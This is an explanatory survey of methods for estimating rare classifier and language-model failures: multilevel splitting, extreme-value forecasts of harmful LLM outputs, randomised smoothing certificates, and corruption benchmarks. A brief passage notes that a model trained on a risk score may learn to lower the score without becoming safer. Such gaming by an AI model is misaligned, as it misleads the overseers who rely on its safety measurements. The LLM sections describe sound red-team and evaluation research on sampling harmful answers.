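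Suppose we make 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph of a stop sign by adding random noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball. Each copy has a *lead*, the classifier's score for "stop" minus its highest score for any other sign. The classifier makes an error when the lead falls to zero. If the lead is usually about 12 but 100 of the copies have a lead of 9 or less, then the probability of a lead of 9 or less is about 0.1.

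The method then discards the other 900 copies and duplicates the remaining 100 at random until there are 1,000 again. To make the duplicates differ, it gives each one many small random changes and undoes any change that takes the copy outside the ball or raises its lead above 9. This step is called *Metropolis–Hastings* sampling. With enough changes, the 1,000 pictures become a fair sample of the noise that produces a lead of 9 or less.

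The next stage starts from the new sample. If its lowest 100 leads are 7 or less, the probability of getting that low is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100. Suppose the following cuts fall at 5, 3 and 1.5, and in the sixth stage 100 of the 1,000 pictures have a lead of zero or below. The classifier misreads those 100 pictures, and the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In general, writing *m* for the lead and *L*<sub>k</sub> for the cuts, which fall from *L*<sub>0</sub> = ∞ to *L*<sub>K</sub> = 0,

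$$\Pr[m\le 0] \;=\; \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big[\,m\le L_k \;\big|\; m\le L_{k-1}\,\big]$$

None of the six steps is rare, so 1,000 pictures are enough to estimate the probability of each. If the samples were independent, the estimate for each step would have a typical error of about 9.5%, and the product of the six estimates would have a typical error of about 23%. Random testing would need roughly 20 million pictures for the same precision.

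Splitting saves less computation than it appears to, because the classifier has to score each picture again after every small change. With 1,000 changes per picture, six stages take about 6 million evaluations. The advantage over random testing grows as failures become rarer. For a failure probability of one in a trillion, splitting needs only twice as many stages, while random testing needs almost ten trillion pictures for comparable precision.

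If there were no errors to find, the stages would go on forever, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running product drops below a chosen minimum and report zero. That zero is a statistical result and doesn't prove that there are no errors, but a positive estimate always comes with actual errors that anyone can check.

The first test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already determined whether the network makes any errors within certain limits in each of 500 cases, and had found that errors exist in 172 of them. Random sampling missed the errors in eight of those 172 cases, even with ten billion samples per case. Splitting found errors in all 172 and correctly reported none in the other 328. A typical run of splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

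Webb and colleagues tested image classifiers with uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball around an image. They used small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and a much larger one, with about two million parameters, for CIFAR-100. Where errors were common enough for random sampling to estimate their probability, its estimates agreed with those from splitting. On the larger network, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and random sampling took about an hour. As the ball shrank, the failure probability fell smoothly to levels too low for random sampling to estimate.

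Webb and colleagues also used splitting to study worst-case training. They trained an MNIST network to resist every perturbation up to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and measured its failure probability under random noise on 50 test images, treating anything below e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) as zero. With noise limited to 0.1, the network was already mostly robust before this training began. At a limit of 0.2 the training helped, but at 0.3 robustness began to decline after about 20 rounds. Training against all perturbations up to one limit therefore did not ensure steady gains under larger noise, even noise of the same simple kind.

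The training method can also prove that an image has no error in its ball, but it ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3. Where it worked, it gave a lower bound on the share of safe images, while splitting gave an upper bound. If an image has a single error that uniform noise would hit with probability 10⁻¹²⁰, splitting counts the image as safe, while a perfect attack counts it as a failure. Webb and colleagues say that the nearest error may matter more than the error rate if there is an effective adversary, but that the rate is more useful if inputs arise by chance.

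All these rates hold for noise that is uniform and independent across pixels, so they don't cover a cloud that darkens the whole picture. Splitting would work just as well with a distribution of clouds, if someone could specify one.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Companies that run language models have a similar problem on a larger scale, because they can test thousands of queries but users send billions. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent at that scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour from a small test by studying the queries that came closest to causing it.

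A language model samples its words from probabilities it computes, so the same query can produce different answers. For each test query, Jones and colleagues measured the probability *p* that the answer shows a given unwanted behaviour. Measuring *p* distinguishes a query with a probability of 1% from one with a probability of one in a billion, although both would usually look harmless in a single test. They forecast the highest *p* among *n* future queries.

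They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family, partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of scores above ψ is

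$$S(\psi) \;=\; 1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\big) \;\approx\; e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

where the approximation holds for high scores. The logarithm of this share is a straight line in ψ. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds, μ + β log *n*, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the forecast score by the same amount.

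For example, suppose a company tests 1,000 queries and, by the line, one query in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 0.06% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score, so one query in 100,000 would score above −0.5, which is a probability of about 19%. The company would expect a query that succeeds that often even though it saw nothing worse than about 1% in its test.

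Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of held-out queries. They generated queries designed to obtain harmful information, tested 100 to 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores, rather than only the highest, were too low in 72%.

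The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses averaged less than 0.02 in absolute terms. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

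Nobody has to specify the distribution of queries to make the forecast, but the test queries must be a random sample from it. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or adapt to the model, and they checked deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. They also compared forecasting with a direct search for bad queries. A search can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss others if it searches the wrong queries or gets stuck.

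### Follow-up work in 2026

Most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute but ignores other wordings of the same answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of any harmful answer by importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it.

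For a language model, the stated distribution is already available, because the model can compute the probability of any text it could write. Weather on a road doesn't come with such probabilities. The estimates matched those from 10,000 random answers per query while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing only one answer per request can hide failures and differences between models. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%.

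Rewording a request without changing its meaning often shifted the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case in a large set of rewordings from a random 30% of them. That test was fairly easy because the remaining set was only about twice as large as the sample and contained the same kinds of request.

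In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast more stringently, using real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one large-error example they chose as an illustration, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others.

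They trace the forecast's error to several causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually tilts the line and makes the forecast too high, which fits the cautious results of Jones and colleagues. If the true curve bends away from the line, the forecast can err in either direction. The third cause, the most troubling for a safety test, is that a rare kind of input may be missing from the test but present in deployment, in which case the forecast tends to be too low. Fitting the line better can't fix this, because scores on common inputs may carry little information about rare ones.

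Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small part and a large part, and fine-tuned the model until forecasts from the small part matched the worst cases in the large part. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs many examples of the rare inputs, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of input that nobody has collected. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

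The road-sign engineer could try the same kind of forecast by running a fleet of test cars and extrapolating from the signs on which the classifier's lead was smallest. The fleet samples the real noise without anyone having to describe it. But if salt spray coats the lens on one drive in 10,000, then 1,000 test drives probably won't include it, and the forecast will apply only to drives without salt spray.

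A search in a simulator that includes salt spray could reveal the failure in minutes, and the engineer could fix it without knowing how often it happens. If it can't be fixed, the engineer has to decide whether the camera is still safe enough to sell. Splitting can estimate how often the classifier fails once there is salt on the lens, but how often salt gets there depends on the roads where people drive.

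## Gaussian noise and the distance to the nearest error

Independent noise has to be far larger than an attack's perturbation to do the same damage to a linear classifier, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. This result relies on the score being a plain sum. A neural network's score isn't, but it might behave like one close to a particular image, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Researchers tested this with *Gaussian noise*, a common model of the electronic noise in a camera's sensor, which adds to each colour value of a picture an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

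### Why random directions miss

A classifier's *decision boundary* is the surface, in the space of all possible pictures, where its answer changes. Suppose the boundary near a photograph is flat and lies at a distance *r*. An attack moves straight towards the boundary and crosses it after a distance *r*. Noise moves in a random direction, and in *d* dimensions a random step of length 1 typically gets only about 1/√*d* closer to the boundary, because nearly all the movement is parallel to it. The noise must therefore be about √*d* times as long as the attack's perturbation to cross. This factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values, and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

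Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor also applies to boundaries that curve very little. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For a purely random direction, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 5*d* times *r*, which for the 224-by-224 photograph is more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary.

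Fawzi and colleagues measured a mixture of noise and attack, in which an attacker looks for the shortest perturbation that causes an error within a random subspace of *m* dimensions. The theorem predicts a length of √(*d*/*m*) times *r*, so an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. They checked this on 1,000 images for each of four networks, from a small digit reader to VGG-19, a large network for ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). On average, the perturbations were between 0% and 10% longer than predicted, even with 1% of the dimensions. For VGG-19, though, 1% still leaves about 1,500 dimensions to search, so the agreement doesn't directly confirm the √*d* factor for noise without any search.

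In another demonstration, they built perturbations only from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed at random places and sizes. These spanned a subspace with one dimension for every 228 in the picture. A search of that subspace still found a combination, too faint to see, that made the network label the picture a pineapple. A short list of natural effects could likewise contain a small, damaging combination, but the weather combines those effects without regard to the classifier. A random draw from a random subspace is a random direction in the full space, so the full factor of √*d* applies again.

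### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to calculate how far away the nearest error is from how often noise causes one. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. With Gaussian noise, that part is a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the picture has. Write *D* for the distance to a flat boundary, μ for the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ(*t*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. A copy is wrong if the draw exceeds *D*, so μ = Φ(−*D*/σ), and solving for the distance gives

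$$D \;=\; -\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Suppose a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the copies of a CIFAR-10 picture with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away from the original picture. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, moves each colour value by about one of the 255 brightness steps, which nobody would notice. The classifier can therefore cope with 99% of heavily speckled pictures and still fail after an invisible change. This seems odd only because our intuition comes from three dimensions, where a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the error.

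The same geometry can account for the CIFAR-10 results of Wang and colleagues, whose network withstood almost all uniform noise of up to 16/255 but no attack of that size. If a flat boundary depends equally on all 3,072 values, and noise of that size crosses it once in a million draws, then the boundary is about 0.17 from the image, because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.036 in each value. An ℓ∞ attack with the same limit can move the image 3.48 towards the boundary, 20 times as far as necessary. So the network could have failed on random noise thousands of times less often than they measured and still scored 0% under attack.

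The distance grows slowly as errors become rarer. These are the formula's values at σ = 0.1:

| Noisy copies misread | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

This could be very useful to a tester estimating the rate of rare failures. If the boundary is flat and an attack finds the nearest error at 0.60, the tester can infer a failure rate of one in a billion within seconds, without billions of random draws. But the estimate is very sensitive to the distance. If the attack missed an error at 0.50, the true rate is about 290 times as high. Attacks can only overstate the distance to the nearest error, so any error they introduce makes the estimated failure rate too low.

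### How well networks fit the formula

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on ordinary images, one on noisy images, and one adversarially. They also tested two ImageNet networks, one trained on ordinary images and one on noisy images. For each test image, they found the Gaussian noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1. If the boundary were flat, that error would be at a distance of 2.33σ. For most images the distance was close to this value, so the attacks found errors about where a linear classifier with the same noise results would have them.

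Results in noise predicted the distance to the nearest error least accurately for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted. Training on noisy pictures and adversarial training both improved on ordinary training by both measures, but noisy pictures raised the tolerable noise level more and adversarial training increased the distance more. A buyer relying on a worst-case test would therefore choose the adversarially trained network, while one relying on a test in Gaussian noise would choose the network trained on noisy pictures. The two tests agree about large differences between networks but can disagree about which of two good ones is better.

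Results for a single image can also be misleading, because the rate of one kind of error locates at most one boundary, and another may be much closer. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda for a miniature poodle, which implies a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with "miniature poodle". An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, but an attack that could aim at any class found one at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

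MNIST's handwritten digits were a clear exception. The adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did worse in most kinds of random noise. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When noise turned a fifth of the pixels black, it classified 27.5% correctly and the ordinary network 81.4%. The adversarially trained network did better only when the noise shifted pixels slightly out of place, with 93.2% correct compared with 89.5%.

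The likely reason is that the network rounds pixels, which works on MNIST but hardly anywhere else. Almost every MNIST pixel is close to pure black or pure white, so rounding each one to the nearer of the two undoes any small change, and this network seems to have learned to do that. An ℓ∞ attack with a small limit can't push any pixel past the halfway point. Gaussian noise has no limit, and at σ = 0.3 it pushes about 5% of pixels past that point, or 37 of the 784 in a digit. Rounding makes the boundary far from flat, so the formula no longer applies. Webb and colleagues had seen a milder version of this when they tested their digit classifier on noise larger than it was trained on.

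Ford and colleagues also tested published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and randomly resizing the picture before classifying it. All relied on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Their inventors could have found the problem in an afternoon by testing on random noise, which requires no gradients or skill in designing attacks.

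Carlini and colleagues included this test in their checklist for defences intended to be general, recommending Gaussian noise of steadily increasing strength. Failing it is a good warning sign, because when the boundary is nearly flat, any real increase in the distance to the nearest error must also reduce errors in noise. The test can also give false alarms, as it would have for the MNIST network, whose resistance to small perturbations was real.

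### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

So far the link between noise and attacks has depended on how flat the boundary is. A theorem about Gaussian noise does without that assumption, but it concerns a different distance. It is a relative of the old result that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest fence. For Gaussian noise, the question is which error set of a given probability grows least in probability when one adds all the points within a distance ε of it. The answer, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell, is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For an error set *E* of any shape that a noisy copy *x* hits with probability μ, the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* therefore gives

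$$\Pr\big[\,\text{distance from } x \text{ to } E \le \varepsilon\,\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So if μ is below one half, at least half of all noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. The half-space formula gave the same expression for the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Here it is an upper limit on the median distance from the noisy copies, and it holds for every classifier.

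The limit matters in practice because networks make many errors in noise. One CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new ones. Another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, misclassified at least one in 1,000 noisy copies for about 40% of test images. Around each of those images, half of the noisy copies must be within 0.31 of an error, or about 1.4 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly. The limit applies to every architecture, so a network can move its errors beyond that distance only by making fewer errors in noise.

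The inequality also gives an upper limit on the error rate when the median distance is known. If the median distance from noisy copies to the nearest error is 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the error rate can't exceed Φ(−5), which is about 3 in 10 million. Supporting that limit by random testing would take about ten million draws without an error. Ford and colleagues estimated the median from 1,000 noisy copies of each image, with an attack of 200 steps on each copy. Their estimate can't replace the ten million draws, because the attack may have missed closer errors. Establishing the limit would require a proof that at least half the copies have no error within 0.5.

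For all five networks, the estimated median distance to the nearest error was close to the largest value the inequality allows. Given their error rates in noise, these networks could hardly have been more robust around noisy pictures. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had improved this robustness mainly by reducing errors in noise. This is the best evidence that a worst-case test measures something that also matters when nobody is attacking.

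But people usually run attacks on clean pictures, and for those the theorem proves nothing in either direction. Suppose a classifier misreads every picture whose distance from some clean photograph is between 0.1 and 1, and reads all others correctly. An attack on that photograph succeeds at a distance of 0.1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 will practically never cause an error, because it almost always lands about 5.54 away, and the chance that it lands within a distance of 1 is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰.

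Another possible classifier classifies everything within a distance of 5.54 of the photograph correctly and everything beyond that incorrectly. It passes any ordinary worst-case test but misclassifies about half of the noisy copies. Neither classifier resembles any trained network observed so far. However, the link between attacks on clean images and errors in noise depends on that observation, which comes from measurements of particular networks from the late 2010s. An adversarial example near a clean image doesn't by itself imply any particular error rate in noise.

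These results cover only Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noise both made networks less accurate on images with severe fog or low contrast.

### Using noise to get a worst-case guarantee

An engineer who doesn't want to rely on flat boundaries can change the classifier. *Randomised smoothing* takes any classifier *f*, called the base classifier, runs it on many noisy copies of a picture, and returns the most common answer. The result is a new, smoothed classifier *g*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how stable its answers are. If *f* gives the answer "stop" on a share *p* > ½ of all possible noisy copies, then *g* answers "stop" for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

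$$R \;=\; \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58 when *p* = 99% and 0.32 when *p* = 90%. Since 1 − *p* is the share of copies that get another answer, this is again the distance to a flat boundary. Here the formula is a guarantee, whatever the shape of *f*'s errors.

To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the picture by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the share of "stop" answers changes. How far could it fall? We know only that *f* answered "stop" on a share *p* of the original cloud. The attacker would like those answers to lie where the shifted cloud has as little weight as possible, compared with the original. Because the noise is Gaussian, the ratio of the two weights depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible *f* therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and answers "stop" on the side away from the shift.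 For that *f*, the share after the shift is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Every other *f* does at least as well. The guarantee also can't be improved without knowing more about *f*, because the worst-case *f* is one that the tester can't rule out. Earlier proofs by other researchers had given smaller radii for the same method.

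In practice nobody knows *p* exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading answer and 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit on *p*, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was too large. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the tester can conclude only that *p* is at least 99.993%, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

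The method worked on full-size ImageNet photographs, where no other method with a guarantee had been practical. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the one listed:

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
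| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These radii are small compared with natural noise. Lowering every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by one brightness step is a change of length 1.52, and sensor noise with a standard deviation of one step has about the same length. Both changes exceed the radius of 1.0, at which the certified accuracy is 37%. The smoothed classifier very probably handles both, because it decides by a vote over far noisier copies of the image, but its certificate doesn't cover them.

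Smoothing has considerable drawbacks. The base classifier has to be trained on noisy pictures, since ordinary training doesn't include them, and a larger σ destroys detail needed for classification. A certificate took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. With 100 noisy copies, classifying a picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, which is too slow for a video camera, and the smoothed classifier gave no answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1% but required 100 times as much computation.

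Smoothing reverses the usual substitution, because the tester gets a worst-case result from a random test and never has to search for an attack. But the result applies only to the smoothed classifier *g*. The base classifier *f* may still have errors right next to the clean picture, so an engineer who certifies *g* and then installs *f* to save time has no guarantee.

### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

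*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes smoothing as still the most widely used way to get a probabilistic guarantee. Methods that give exact guarantees still scale poorly to large networks. One big improvement to smoothing since 2019 is to clean up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, before classifying it. This lets an off-the-shelf classifier serve as the base, and the approach has the best results at small radii.

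The choice of σ has been harder to improve. A low σ gives good certified accuracy at small radii but can't certify large ones, while a high σ can certify larger radii but gets more pictures wrong. The best value differs widely from picture to picture. Simply choosing σ separately for each picture would break the proof, because an attacker's change to the picture might also change the choice. Sun and colleagues therefore use two smoothed networks. One chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The other classifies the picture with that σ and certifies a radius for the answer. The whole system is certified up to the smaller of the two radii, and the chance that its certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each network's certificate is wrong.

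This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the picture. These are relative gains, so an accuracy of 50% would rise by about 8 points at the first radius. The system needs about 60% more computation than standard smoothing to classify a picture.

Researchers still appear to be studying how much computation sampling requires, judging by the titles of *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). The method has also become a standard way to measure robustness. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) compares Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a newer design, and uses the formula of Cohen and colleagues to measure their certified robustness.

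*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies randomized smoothing outside image classification, to a system that detects intrusions in network traffic. The system's accuracy under attack was higher than its certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Some of that gap is an artefact, because accuracy under attack was measured only on inputs that the system classified correctly to begin with, while certified accuracy was measured on all inputs. The attacks were also weak, since they were designed against a different model and then transferred.

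Other versions change the noise to suit the perturbation. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) mentions certificates for changes to a limited number of inputs, for tampering with training data, and for rotating or shifting a picture. The last kind would suit a camera on a loose mount better than any ℓ2 certificate. To use it, the engineer has to describe the movement with a formula and draw random values for its angle and distance, which is easy for a loose mount but much harder for rain on the lens.

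## Fog, blur and contrast: adversarially trained models on corrupted images

Fog usually changes an image far more than the norm ball allows, so passing a worst-case test doesn't guarantee that a classifier will be accurate in fog. Training against small attacks might still help if it makes a network rely on more robust features of the image. Several research groups tested this between 2019 and 2021, with conflicting results.

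### Fifteen corruptions as a guess about nature

The test images came from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that damage ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the picture (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each comes in five severities, and the resulting 75 sets of photographs are known as *ImageNet-C*. *CIFAR-10-C* does the same for the small CIFAR-10 pictures. The damage is the same for every network. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions and supply four others for tuning.

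They define *corruption robustness* as the average accuracy over a distribution *C* of corruptions *c*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(c(x))=y\big]\Big]$$

Corruption robustness is probabilistic robustness with corruptions as the noise. Its definition weights each corruption by its approximate real-world frequency, but the benchmark doesn't include these frequencies. It gives equal weight to its fifteen main corruptions and to the five severities of each. Noise and blur therefore make up 47% of the score and fog 7%, whether the camera will be used on a foggy coast or in a desert. Rain on the lens appears only among the four extra corruptions, and low sun doesn't appear at all. Building the benchmark still required guessing which effects matter, how strong they get and how much each should count.

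Researchers average the results in two ways. Some report plain accuracy over all the damaged pictures. Others report the *mean corruption error* (mCE), which first compares the network with a baseline on each corruption. If *E*<sub>s,c</sub> is the network's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{baseline}}_{s,c}}$$

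and the mCE is the average of the 15 ratios. Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the baseline. ResNet-50, a later standard network, has an mCE of 76.7%, but this improvement comes mostly from being more accurate in general. It misclassifies 23.9% of undamaged photographs, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. The extra errors that corruption causes are slightly more numerous for ResNet-50, at 105% of AlexNet's.

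### Conflicting results for adversarial training

In their work on Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks released by others, and both did much worse than ordinary ones. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained networks with several limits on attack size and found both gains and losses. All the training attacks in this table are ℓ∞, and the figures are average accuracies on corrupted images.

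| Test images | Network | Attack limit in training | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (Ford) | Wide ResNet | 8/255 | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C (Kireev) | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C (Kireev) | ResNet-18 | 1/255 | 74.6% | 82.7% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet-C (Kireev) | ResNet-18 | best of several | 47.5% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet-C (Rusak) | ResNet-50 | as released | 39.2% | 29.1% |
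| ImageNet-C (Rusak) | ResNet-152 | as released | 45.0% | 35.0% |

The effect of adversarial training varies widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. In the experiment by Ford and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 51.1% to 80.2% under frosted-glass blur and from 59.3% to 82.8% under shot noise. But it lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 72.7% in fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% under reduced contrast. At the most severe contrast reduction, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

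Which network is better therefore depends on how much weight each corruption gets. By these figures, adversarial training loses an average of about 16.5 points under fog and contrast and gains about 7.9 under the other 13 corruptions. If those 13 stay equally common, adversarial training is better overall as long as fog and low contrast make up less than 32% of the corrupted images. They make up 13% of the benchmark, but their share could easily exceed 32% for a camera on a foggy coast.

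The result also depends on how the errors are averaged. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10-C in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0% but worsened the mCE, measured relative to the ordinary network, from 100% to 108%. It cut the error rate under frosted-glass blur from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46, and raised it under brightness changes from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55. The gain under blur is about three times the loss under brightness in percentage points, but because the mCE averages ratios, the loss counts for almost three times as much as the gain in that measure.

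Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average error rate, and the adversarially trained network scores better than the ordinary one. On the same data, it scores worse if the ordinary network is the baseline.

Neither average includes undamaged pictures, though most cameras take many of them. On those, the adversarially trained network of Yin and colleagues was 87.3% accurate and the ordinary one 96.3%. The adversarially trained network is therefore the better choice for overall accuracy only if at least 71% of the pictures are as badly damaged as those in the benchmark.

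### Radius, dataset and compressed images

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attack limit used in training. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had mostly tested released networks, whose makers had chosen the limit to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, reducing the limit from 8/255 to 1/255 raised accuracy from 73.8% to 82.7%. A higher limit lowers accuracy on uncorrupted images, and beyond some point that loss outweighs the gain in robustness. At 1/255, accuracy on uncorrupted images was 93.3%, only 1.8 points lower than with ordinary training.

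The released ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested had lost much more accuracy on undamaged photographs. It classified 60.5% of them correctly, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary network. On damaged ones, the ordinary network kept 52% of its accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 48%. If the adversarially trained network had also kept 52%, it would still have trailed the ordinary one by 7.7 points instead of 10.1. So most of its deficit on ImageNet-C may reflect poor accuracy in general rather than unusual sensitivity to corruption.

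Even with the same limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues measured a gain of 4.6 points and Kireev and colleagues a loss of 0.8. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. The gain also depends on the dataset. On 100 ImageNet classes, it was only 0.2 points with the best ℓ∞ limit and 0.9 with the best ℓ2 limit, compared with 8.1 and 8.8 points on CIFAR-10-C. The best limits avoided the losses seen on ImageNet, but it is unclear why they helped so little on the larger photographs.

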